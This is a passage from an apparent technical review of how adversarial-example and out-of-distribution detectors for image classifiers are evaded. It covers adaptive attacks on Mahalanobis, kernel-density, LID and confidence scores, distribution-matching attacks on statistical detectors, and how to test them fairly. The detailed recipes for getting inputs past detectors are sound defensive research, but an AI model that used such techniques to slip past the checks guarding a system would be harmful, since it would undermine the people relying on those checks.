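The detector did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC against PGD was 96.6%, compared with 78.5% for the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector and 73.8% for a detector that Cohen and colleagues built from Deep kNN's p-values. Most of the detector's performance came from one measurement, the distance to the helpful images. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, that measurement alone had an AUROC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all four measurements together.

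For the adaptive test, Cohen and colleagues added a term to Carlini and Wagner's attack that pulled the altered image's features towards those of certain training images. On 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the detector's accuracy fell from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that the detector was robust.

But the attack moved the picture towards the wrong training images, the ones that had helped the network classify the *original*. Most of these presumably show the original class, so moving towards them works against changing the label. The detector checks whether the altered picture is close to the images that support the picture's *new* label, and nothing in the attack moved it towards those. The attack also used only the last feature layer, and the attacker didn't have the detector's parameters.

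Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the attack should have targeted the altered image's own neighbours, but said that differentiating through a nearest-neighbour search wasn't feasible. Sitawarin and Wagner avoid that problem by fixing a set of training images, called guide samples, and computing gradients only through the distances to them. An attacker could likewise choose training images that support the wrong label and pull the altered image's features towards them. This would lower the distance that the detector relies on most and help change the label, so a loss of one percentage point under the original attack is weak evidence of robustness.

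## How are Mahalanobis, density and local-dimension detectors attacked?

To evade these detectors, an adaptive attacker usually minimises a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score:

$$L(x') + \lambda\, s(x')$$

Here $L(x')$ is small when the altered input $x'$ gets the label the attacker wants, $s(x')$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ is its weight. This attack works against density and Mahalanobis detectors. It failed against detectors based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around an input. But those detectors accepted adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, even when the attacker had ignored the detector.

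### A density term from malware research

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they first presented in 2013, added a density term to attacks on classifiers that had no separate detector. An attacker who only lowers the classifier's score for "malicious", $g(x)$, may end up far from all the training data. The score is almost arbitrary there, and its gradient may be too flat to follow. So they had the attacker minimise

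$$g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The $x_i$ are $n$ legitimate examples. The kernel $k$ is a function that peaks where $x$ and $x_i$ coincide, and $h$ sets the width of the peak. The sum is large where legitimate data are dense, so subtracting it draws the attack towards them. When a handwritten 3 was altered until a linear classifier labelled it a 7, the result barely resembled a 7 without the density term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits with it.

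The density term had mixed effects on attacks against classifiers of PDF files. The classifiers used keyword counts as features, and the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was nearly always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, and the density term made that attack less successful by leading it away from the shortest route. The term helped attacks against a neural network, because the network's score was so flat far from the boundary that many attacks couldn't start without it.

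When the defender's score measures density, the attacker has to take this longer route, and the detector's protection comes from the extra length. Biggio and colleagues therefore suggested that classifiers should enclose the legitimate data more tightly, although they expected this to cause more false alarms. They noted that mimicry may be impossible for some attackers, since a malicious file must still contain a working exploit. Someone altering a photograph is restricted only by the limit on the perturbation.

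### Kernel density on digits and photographs

Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector in 2017 that applies the same kind of estimate to a network's features. If the classifier gives an input the label $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, the density is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(s)\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

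where $z$ gives the features and $\sigma$ is the kernel's width. The detector rejects inputs with low density.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner didn't need an adaptive attack. They ran their ordinary attack on each test image, and 80% of the time the adversarial example had a higher density than the original. The detector did catch oblivious attacks on MNIST, so there they added a penalty to the attack:

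$$\max\left(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\right)$$

Because $\epsilon$ is the median of $-\log\mathrm{KDE}$ over the training set, the penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half the training images.

The logarithm gives the attacker a usable gradient. For a single reference image at a distance of $5\sigma$, the kernel's value is $e^{-25}$, or about $10^{-11}$, and its slope is almost as small. Its logarithm is −25, with a slope of $10/\sigma$. With many reference images, the gradient with respect to the features is

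$$\nabla_z \log \mathrm{KDE} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\left(\bar m - z\right)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the training features, weighted by each one's kernel value. Each step moves the features towards the average of the training examples around them.

On MNIST, the average $L_2$ perturbation rose from 2.05 without a detector to 3.81 with it, an increase of 86%. Carlini and Wagner noted that people could begin to notice changes of that size. The detector did make evasion harder, but the increase probably overstates the protection at an ordinary false-positive rate, because the attack aimed for a density above the median, and a detector with its threshold there would reject half of all legitimate images. Keeping the reference data secret gave no extra protection. An attacker who built a density estimate from 5% of the training data, while the defender used the other 95%, succeeded with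 the same distortion.

In the same set of experiments, a detector based on the classifier's outputs did about as well on MNIST and much better on CIFAR-10. It runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off (dropout) and measures how much the outputs vary. Evading it took an average perturbation of 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it increased the perturbation needed about fivefold, to 1.1, though people still couldn't see the change. The dropout score isn't a plain confidence score, because it also measures how stable the outputs are, but its results show that using features instead of outputs was not what made a detector hard to evade.

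### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a neighbour-based score that is harder to minimise directly. It measures how quickly the number of data points grows as one moves away from an input. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of the input. The local intrinsic dimensionality is

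$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

in the limit as $r$ goes to zero. If the data fill an $m$-dimensional region evenly, $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$ and the formula gives exactly $m$. In practice, one estimates it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest reference points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

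Suppose $k$ is 4 and the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The LID estimate is about 1.7. If they are at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it rises to about 26, because the neighbours lie close to the edge of the neighbourhood, as they would in a high-dimensional space. The distance to the fourth neighbour is 4 in both cases, so a kNN distance wouldn't separate them. Doubling every distance leaves the LID estimate unchanged.

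Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), because normal images occupy a relatively low-dimensional part of the feature space and a perturbation can push an image out of it in many directions. They estimated each image's LID at every layer from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 normal images, then trained a logistic regression on these estimates. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 98.94% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 91.35% for kernel density.

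They then tried an adaptive attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, adding the LID of the layer just before the softmax to the attack's objective. The attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, 97.2% of house numbers and every MNIST digit when the detector used only this layer, and on every image when the detector used all the layers. They concluded that including LID in the objective did not make detection harder.

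### Ignoring LID worked better than attacking it

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the adaptive attack had failed because gradient descent couldn't minimise the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) term. The gradient of the LID estimate only reflects distances to an image's current neighbours. The attacker needs the image to have different neighbours, and following the gradient may not lead to them. The attack produced images that were either still classified correctly or still had a suspicious LID.

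The formula also suggests that lowering the LID estimate may at first work against changing the label. To lower the estimate, an attacker must increase the average of $\log(r_k/r_i)$, which means moving closer to the nearest neighbours while staying away from the $k$-th. At the start of an attack, those nearest neighbours probably share the image's original class.

Athalye and colleagues dropped the LID term and used the ordinary attack with a high confidence setting $\kappa$, so that the wrong label won by a wide margin. Changing each pixel by at most 0.015 of its range (about 4/255) reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The LID detector accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

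A likely reason is that low-confidence attacks stop near a boundary, where the closest images of several classes are about equally far away, and this gives a high LID. A confident example lies further inside the wrong class, so some of its neighbours are much closer than others. But confidence can't be the whole explanation. When Ma and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM images, it had an AUROC of 91.61% against 50 steps of the basic iterative method, which also produces confident mistakes. Perhaps those attacks went too far past the wrong class, while an attack that looks for the smallest change meeting a set margin stops at a more typical point.

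Training the detector on high-confidence attacks didn't solve the problem. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained a separate detector for each of five confidence settings, then one on a mixture of all five. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector caught on CIFAR-10.

| Confidence setting $\kappa$ | Detector trained on the same setting | Detector trained on all five |
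|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.17 | 44.58 |
| 10 | 65.35 | 43.05 |
| 20 | 43.18 | 42.67 |
| 30 | 43.31 | 43.69 |
| 40 | 40.38 | 41.65 |

The detector in the left column has an unrealistic advantage because the defender knows both the attack and its confidence setting. It still missed more than half the attacks once $\kappa$ reached 20. The mixture halved the detection rate on the easiest attacks and helped little on the others.

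The attacker didn't need access to the classifier either, at least on MNIST. Lu and colleagues used the elastic-net attack, which also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, to make confident adversarial examples on a different network, then submitted them to the original. At the highest confidence setting, the detector caught about 31% of the images and the classifier labelled fewer than 2% correctly, so roughly two-thirds were both mislabelled and accepted. The method was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where most of the examples failed to fool the original classifier.

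### A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness

The attack by Ma and colleagues did not limit the size of the perturbation, so in principle it could have replaced each image with an ordinary photograph of another class, which the detector would normally accept. The 100% failure rate therefore meant only that the search hadn't found a successful perturbation, not that none existed.

Ignoring the detector also worked better than attacking it, which can't happen when an adaptive attack works properly, because an attacker who knows about the detector can always submit the examples that an oblivious attacker would have used. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs for defences in general, such as a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks don't, and a success rate that doesn't rise with a larger perturbation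 limit. They also argue that if the same perturbation breaks two defences, the one that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than the one that takes one second.

Carlini and Wagner had run into this problem with the dropout detector. Their first adaptive attack treated the detector's verdict as an extra class, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples, which would have made it seem fairly robust if they had stopped there. The dropout score varied too widely for the attack to balance it against the other terms. They replaced the score with the average loss over several networks, each with different units switched off, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time.

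### Lee and colleagues' adaptive test

The Mahalanobis distance is much easier to minimise than LID because its reference points, the class means, don't change as the input moves. Lee and colleagues used this in their own test of the detector on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They chose a target class and searched for an image with the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance to it.

Lee and colleagues made images that looked like random noise but that the classifier gave the target label. They called these garbage images. They made one set by minimising the Mahalanobis distance in the last feature layer alone, and another by minimising it at the end of every residual block, the repeated unit that makes up a ResNet. The full Mahalanobis detector separated both sets from CIFAR-10 test images better than MSP, ODIN or LID did, and they concluded that the method was robust to these attacks.

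That conclusion was too strong. The full detector adjusts an image slightly to reduce its distance before computing the score, and Lee and colleagues found this step very useful for catching garbage images. The attack they describe makes these images by minimising the distance without accounting for the step. Each image is therefore already near a minimum, and the step can reduce its distance only a little. The step also moves every pixel by a fixed amount, however small the gradient is, which would tend to increase the distance from a minimum. An attacker could correct for this by minimising the score computed after the step.

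The test also covered only attempts to get a foreign input accepted. It did not show how much an attacker would have to change a real photograph to get it mislabelled and accepted.

Lee and colleagues argued that it is a strong assumption that an attacker knows the class means and covariance, because computing them requires information about the training data. Later experiments suggest that an attacker can estimate them well enough from other data.

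### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, published in July 2026, took the Mahalanobis detector from 100% detection to 0% with a very small penalty. The attack differs from most in this literature because the perturbation has a minimum size and no maximum. It starts from an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly as $y$, and looks for an $x'$ such that

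$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \ge \epsilon \quad\text{and the classifier still answers } y$$

After each step that lowers the loss for the correct label, the method checks whether the image is closer than $\epsilon$ to the original and, if so, moves it back out to at least that distance. The image turns into coloured noise while the classifier remains almost 100% confident in the original label. In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 8% of those at an $L_2$ distance of 16. By comparison, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the common limit of 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of only about 1.7.

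This is close to the goal of getting an OOD input accepted, but the input must also receive a particular label. Unlike a small-perturbation attack, it makes a change that anyone who looked at the image would notice, so the threat is to systems that nobody is watching.

Borji set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of held-out clean images. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, MSP and the energy score caught none of the distorted images at any size, while the Mahalanobis distance caught all of them, even at an $L_2$ distance of 1. The Mahalanobis distance also caught 98% of ordinary PGD images, and MSP caught none. Most of these results held for a much larger network on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

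The adaptive version adds $\lambda$ times the Mahalanobis distance to the loss. The table gives results (%) at an $L_2$ distance of about 12. Success means the classifier kept the original label. Borji fitted the held-out detector on data that the attack didn't use.

| $\lambda$ | Success | Caught by the attacked detector | Caught by the held-out detector | Caught by MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
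| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.001$, the attack evaded both Mahalanobis detectors and MSP with no drop in its success rate, so combining the scores wouldn't have helped. At higher weights the success rate fell, though the images still passed as normal. The penalty probably drew many of them to the nearest class instead of the correct one.

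The held-out result means the attacker didn't need the detector's exact means and covariance. They still needed the classifier's weights, because the attack computes gradients through the classifier's features. The same weight of 0.001 also worked on an adversarially trained network that kept 45% accuracy under PGD, again reducing detection from 100% to 0% with a 100% attack success rate.

Borji calls the evasion free because neither the attack's success nor the size of the perturbation changed. But the size stayed at about 12 because that was the minimum the attack enforced. The attack set no upper limit, so the experiment can't show how much extra perturbation evading a detector requires. It does show that MSP failed without any adaptation by the attacker, while the Mahalanobis distance failed only once the attacker took it into account.

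### Other distances and a transformer

Not every distance score had the original advantage. Borji also tested two other versions of the Mahalanobis distance, one with a separate covariance matrix for each class and one that used an earlier layer, as well as the cosine-based kNN score of Sun and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of images each detector caught.

| Attack | Shared covariance, last layer | Separate covariances, last layer | Shared covariance, earlier layer | Cosine kNN |
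|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Not adapted to any detector | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Adapted to the last layer | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Adapted to both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kNN score caught none of the images, even before the attack adapted. Their features kept a high cosine similarity to those of training images. The attack had presumably made the feature vectors much longer without turning them far from the direction of their class. A score that depends only on direction can't detect a change in length, just as it couldn't detect the point $(20,0)$ in the two-class example.

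An attack on one detector also defeated another on the same layer because both measure closeness to the same class means. A detector using an earlier layer caught 22% of the images until the attack included that layer too.

The detector with separate covariances at first seemed to resist the adaptive attack, catching every attacked image at every value of $\lambda$. Borji traced this to a calibration error. The threshold had been set on the same images used to fit the detector, which made it so strict that the detector also rejected 77% of new clean images. With a threshold set on held-out images, detection fell to 0%.

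The error is easy to make because a covariance matrix fits the data used to estimate it more closely than it fits new data. Suppose each class's covariance is estimated from 5,000 images with 512 independent Gaussian features. A threshold that accepts 95% of those images would reject nearly 60% of new ones. If all 50,000 training images were used to estimate one shared matrix, the same kind of threshold would reject only about 7% of new images.

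Detection also depended on the network. Borji trained a small vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another, to 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance caught 1% of the distorted images made for this network at an $L_2$ distance of 1 and only 50% at 16, compared with 100% throughout on the ResNet. MSP still caught none. A penalty weight of 0.001 again reduced detection to practically zero without reducing the attack's success rate, although that rate fell faster at higher weights than on the ResNet. These results come from a single small transformer and may not hold for larger ones.

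### Matching whole distributions

An attacker who makes a distance too small may reveal the attack. In the earlier example with 512 features, normal inputs have an average squared distance of 512, and almost none are near zero. A defender could therefore reject unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones. A defender who inspected many inputs together might also notice that they were all close to the class means.

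Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, avoid this by making the features of a whole set of attacked images spread out like those of normal images. They call the method the statistical indistinguishability attack. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how different two sets of points are. For normal features $a$ and attacked features $b$, its square is

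$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs and $k$ is a Gaussian kernel, which is large when two points are close. The last term rewards attacked features for being near normal ones. The middle term penalises them for crowding together, so they can't all move to the same spot.

The attack starts from $m$ images $x_j$ and chooses a perturbation $\delta_j$ and a target label $t_j$ for each. It then minimises

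$$\gamma \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{MMD}_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(x_j+\delta_j,\, t_j)$$

The first sum covers every layer $\ell$ and compares the attacked images with normal images that the classifier assigns to the target classes. The method averages over three sets of normal images to reduce overfitting to any one set. In the main example, Kaya and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 steps of PGD on batches of 250 images and changing each pixel by at most 0.03 of its range, or about 8/255.

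They first tested detectors that judge whether a set of images is all normal or all adversarial. Having many examples should help such a detector find small differences. An older version that compared raw pixels failed even when Carlini and Wagner gave it 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, but a newer one that compares features caught ordinary PGD every time with only 30 attacked images.

Images altered to look normal at one layer were still detected at other layers. Matching only the last feature layer reduced detection there to 1% for sets of 100 images, but detectors at most of the earlier layers still caught 80% to 100% of the sets. Similarly, when only the fifth layer was matched, detection was 3% at that layer and 100% at the fourteenth.

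When the attack matched all the layers at once, 97% of the images received their target label. Detectors at every layer flagged at most 3% of the sets of 100, which is no better than chance because the tests allow a 5% false-positive rate. Kaya and colleagues found that a detector needed more than 1,000 attacked images to perform acceptably. Those images would also have to be in one batch, because the test assumes that a set is entirely normal or entirely adversarial. An attacker who submits a few images among ordinary traffic would be even harder to detect.

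Matching the distributions too closely made the attack less likely to produce the intended label. With $\gamma = 1$, every attack changed the label, and the feature-based detector caught 20% of sets when it had 300 images. With $\gamma = 32$, label success fell to 97% and detection to 6%. Raising $\gamma$ to 128 reduced detection to 0.3%, but only 58% of the images got the intended label.

The same attack, with no changes for particular targets, also reduced published detectors that examine single images to near chance. A good match would explain this, since any score computed from one layer's features would then have nearly the same distribution for attacked and normal images. A detector could in principle still look for unusual combinations of features across layers, because the objective matches each layer separately. Several of the detectors that Kaya and colleagues defeated had already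 passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

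## Which score gives way first when each is attacked directly?

The confidence score usually fails first when an attacker tries to get an OOD image accepted, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance often fails first when the attacker tries to get a normal image rejected. Neither result should reassure a defender much, because after tiny changes to the pixels, most scores on ordinary networks performed at or below chance.

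### A vision transformer under attack

Fort compared the scores on one large vision transformer, pretrained on a big photograph collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 supplied the out-of-distribution images. The two datasets are hard to tell apart because both contain tiny photographs of everyday things and only the classes differ. Even so, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 97.98% before any attack, slightly above the human benchmark of about 96%.

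For each score, the attack altered each of 128 CIFAR-10 images in 30 small FGSM steps, following that score's gradient to make the image look more normal. The CIFAR-100 images stayed unaltered. The table gives AUROCs (%) at the point where the largest pixel change was 1/255, or one level on the usual 256-level scale.

| Score | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28 | 27.48 | 66.80 |
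| Mahalanobis | 97.98 | 41.33 | 56.65 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11 | 71.84 | 25.27 |

Fort also attacked a detector built on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares the image's best match among normal class names with its best match among foreign ones. Its AUROC fell from 94.68% to below 10%, the worst result of all. However, CLIP is a different network, so the drop may be due to the network rather than the score.

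Averaging the scores of two networks made the detector harder to evade. Fort used two transformers that took images 224 pixels wide instead of 384, and attacked the average directly. With the ordinary distance, the networks' AUROCs fell to 56.14% and 54.94% when they were attacked separately, but the AUROC of their average fell only to 68.67%. With the relative distance, the AUROCs fell to 69.82% and 68.53% separately and 78.64% for the average. (The published table gives the last drop as 9.05 points, but the AUROCs before and after the attack differ by 19.05.) Adding a second network therefore helped the ordinary distance almost as much as switching to the relative distance did, perhaps because one perturbation had to work on both networks.

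### What the losses mean at a working threshold

AUROCs below 50% exaggerate the differences between scores. Suppose an attack gives foreign images the same distribution of scores as normal images. The AUROC is then 50%, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate catches 5% of the attacked images. Pushing the scores further can lower the AUROC from 50% to zero, but it only lowers the detection rate from 5% to 0%.

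One can make a rough conversion by assuming that the normal and attacked scores follow bell curves with the same spread. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of attacked images caught at a 5% false-positive rate is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}) - 1.645\right)$$

Before the attack, Fort's AUROCs correspond to detection rates of about 72% for MSP, 90% for the Mahalanobis distance and 85% for the relative distance. After it, they correspond to 0.6%, 2.5% and 20%. These rates are only illustrations because they assume the scores follow bell curves, which real scores don't do exactly. But they suggest that the 14-point AUROC gap between MSP and the Mahalanobis distance after the attack made almost no practical difference. The relative distance remained somewhat useful, but it would still have missed about four in five images.

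The relative Mahalanobis distance is less fragile than its rivals, but it isn't robust, because it loses 25 points even when no pixel moves by more than one step. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) overstates this result by citing it as showing that the distance can serve as a robust detector.

### Why did the relative distance do best?

The relative distance degraded least under direct attack, even though it cancels most of the quadratic term that distinguishes the ordinary distance from confidence. This result fits poorly with the usual argument for distances.

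The term that the relative distance cancels may have helped the attacker. The ordinary distance adds up deviations in every direction of feature space, including many in which the classes don't differ. An attacker can lower the total by shrinking many small deviations, without making the image resemble any particular class. The relative distance mostly cancels those deviations, so the attacker has to move the features along the directions that separate the classes. If this explanation is right, the information that makes the ordinary distance good at catching oblivious attacks is also what an adaptive attacker can change most easily.

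The attack may instead have worked less well on the relative distance. That score is the difference between two large quantities whose gradients partly cancel, so the direction of each step may be less reliable. Fort chose the step size arbitrarily and used the same one for both distances.

The published results don't show which explanation is right, and Fort's other experiments complicate both. When photographs of house numbers replaced CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, the attack lowered the ordinary distance from 99.40% to 34.47% and the relative distance from 97.19% to 43.22%, leaving a gap of 9 points instead of 30. On the smaller images, 224 pixels wide, the gap was 14 points.

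Resolution mattered more than the choice of score. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and Fort enlarged them to 384 before the attack, which gave the attacker 144 times as many values to change. When the attack changed the original small images, the ordinary distance kept an AUROC of 93.11% and the relative distance 90.13%. That experiment used only 32 images, so the 3-point reversal could easily be chance, but the effect of resolution is too large to be. An attacker who can submit only small images would therefore do far worse than the main results suggest.

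### How strong was the attack?

With a sample of 128 images, each AUROC has a standard error of at most about 4.4 percentage points. The 30-point gap between the two distances is therefore too large to be sampling error, and the 14-point gap between MSP and the ordinary distance is probably real. The starting AUROCs were within 4 points of each other, so the starting differences are too small to explain the final ones.

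The strength of the attack is a bigger concern. Each step changed a pixel by 0.0003 of its range, so a pixel needed at least 13 steps to reach 1/255. Fort used the score each image had when its largest pixel change reached that limit, although many other pixels could still have moved further. PGD would have held the pixels at the limit in place and kept moving the rest. A stronger attack would probably have lowered all three AUROCs, though not necessarily by the same amount.

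Softmax can also make MSP look harder to attack than it is. The slope of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is $p_c(1-p_c)$. If the winning logit leads by 20, then $1-p_c$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to distinguish $p_c$ from 1. The computed gradient can then be exactly zero, and the attack stands still. An attacker can avoid this by using the log-odds:

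$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = a_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c} e^{a_j}$$

This increases with $p_c$, but its slope with respect to $a_c$ is always 1. The gradient problem is worst when the attacker starts from a confident normal image and tries to make the detector reject it. Fort's attack started from foreign images, and MSP still came last, so fixing the gradients could only have made MSP's result worse.

### Other direct comparisons

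In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked both normal and foreign images, using ten steps and a limit of 1/255. Against MSP, the attack made the outputs more uniform for normal images and more concentrated on one class for foreign ones. Against the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, it targeted the logistic regression that combines the layers.

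Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked the two kinds of image separately and allowed changes of up to 8/255. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, used the same limit on a network they had trained to withstand such attacks. The table gives AUROCs (%) before and after each attack.

| Study | Network and normal data | Limit | Images attacked | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
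|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | Foreign | 94.3 → 27.5 | 98.0 → 41.3 | 97.1 → 71.8 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Foreign | 97.5 → 17.2 | 99.5 → 49.5 | 95.1 → 44.6 |
| | | | Normal | 97.5 → 44.8 | 99.5 → 13.6 | 95.1 → 42.7 |
| | Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Foreign | 87.9 → 12.9 | 95.1 → 27.9 | 91.5 → 36.1 |
| | | | Normal | 87.9 → 26.9 | 95.1 → 5.3 | 91.5 → 36.5 |
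| Chen and colleagues | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | Both | 91.6 → 10.3 | 88.5 → 32.5 | – |
| | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 1/255 | Both | 71.9 → 2.4 | 70.9 → 17.9 | – |
| | DenseNet, traffic signs | 1/255 | Both | 98.5 → 73.3 | 98.3 → 70.5 | – |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Robustly trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Foreign | 89.9 → 78.5 | – | 83.2 → 74.4 |
| | | | Normal | 89.9 → 76.8 | – | 83.2 → 69.7 |

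On the ordinary transformers, both distances scored higher than MSP whenever the attacker altered foreign images. But all the results at 8/255 were below 50%, so even the distances gave little protection. The relative distance didn't repeat its 30-point lead over the ordinary one, leading by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and trailing by 5 on CIFAR-10.

The order changed when the attacker tried to get normal images rejected, with the ordinary distance becoming the weakest score on both datasets. A plausible reason is that the distance grows without limit as features move away from the classes in almost any direction, whereas lowering the confidence requires moving features towards a boundary between classes.

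Poor gradients may also partly explain why MSP did better here. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used ten steps on these transformers, but checked that their attacks had enough steps only on networks trained for robustness. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a logit-based loss against a network without such training. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, altering the normal images reduced an entropy-like confidence score from 90.63% to 0.37%. The network and score were different, but the result shows that confidence can collapse in this direction too.

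Chen and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector lost less than MSP on both CIFAR datasets and slightly more on traffic signs. They also tested ODIN, a softmax score, which ended at 28.5% on CIFAR-10, 21.0% on CIFAR-100 and 75.4% on traffic signs, beating the Mahalanobis detector on two of the three. The use of features therefore can't fully explain the Mahalanobis detector's lead over MSP. Both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector adjust the image before scoring it. The attack on the Mahalanobis detector left this step out, and ODIN faced the same attack as MSP, so both may have had an easier test than MSP.

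The Mahalanobis detector did better than MSP but still missed most of the attacked foreign images. On CIFAR-10, with thresholds that passed 95% of the attacked normal images, the Mahalanobis detector missed 89.75% of the foreign ones and MSP missed 99.98%.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues targeted the softmax outputs in their attack, not the relative distance. They acknowledge that this may overestimate the distance's robustness, yet the relative distance still finished below MSP. However, it started 7 points behind and lost fewer points than MSP when they altered foreign images. Their training method also favours confidence scores, because it trains the network to give stable, nearly uniform outputs for foreign images.

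Training of this kind doesn't always reverse the order. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested networks trained with an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, which also uses attacked foreign images. On CIFAR-10, MSP kept 53.8% under an attack on foreign images, and the ordinary distance kept 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, the distance kept 54.3% and MSP kept 31.7%.

In more recent tests under attack, reported in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the Mahalanobis distance generally did better than output-based scores such as entropy and ODIN. These results are evidence about direct attacks only where each attack targeted the score being tested. Even with features trained specifically for distance-based detection, the Mahalanobis distance missed an average of 68.40% of foreign images.

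Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked only confidence-based detectors in *Better the Devil you Know*, so their results can't rank the two kinds of score. They do help explain why confidence scores are so easy to evade. The attack altered images from outside the training distribution until the classifier gave them a chosen label with high confidence, which also got them past the detector. It succeeded on 81.6% of internet photographs against ODIN, and on 47.1% of images from another collection against a network trained to give low confidence on synthetic outliers. With a distance score, the attacker at least has to control something besides the label and its confidence.

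### What a fair test would require

A fair test would measure $\rho_s(x)$, the smallest perturbation that evades detection, for each score at equal false-positive rates. None of the studies in the table reports this. If one score fails at 0.2/255 and another at 0.8/255, both may look equally weak when tested only at 1/255. Fort's curves of AUROC against perturbation size are the closest available evidence, and they show AUROC falling fastest for MSP.

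To find the smallest perturbation that works, an attacker can set a limit on its size, halve the limit after a success, raise it after a failure, and continue until the smallest limit that succeeded is close to the largest that failed. For MSP, the attack should use the log-odds. For a Mahalanobis distance, it should target one class at a time, because the nearest class can change during the attack and abruptly change the gradient's direction. Both attacks should try several target classes and random starting points, and keep the smallest successful perturbation.

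The attack also needs enough steps. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 120, the AUROC on attacked foreign images fell only from 80.15% to 79.56%, so their attack had nearly converged. They also tried an attack that needs no gradients. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, it reduced MSP's AUROC to 78.39%, while PGD reduced it to 67.93%. If the gradient-free attack had been stronger than PGD, misleading gradients would have been the likely cause. These checks covered confidence scores on a robustly trained network, and a distance score would need separate checks.

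Another check, which takes almost no extra work, is to run the images made to fool each detector through the other. If images made to fool MSP evade the distance detector with smaller perturbations than a direct attack on it could find, the direct attack was poor.

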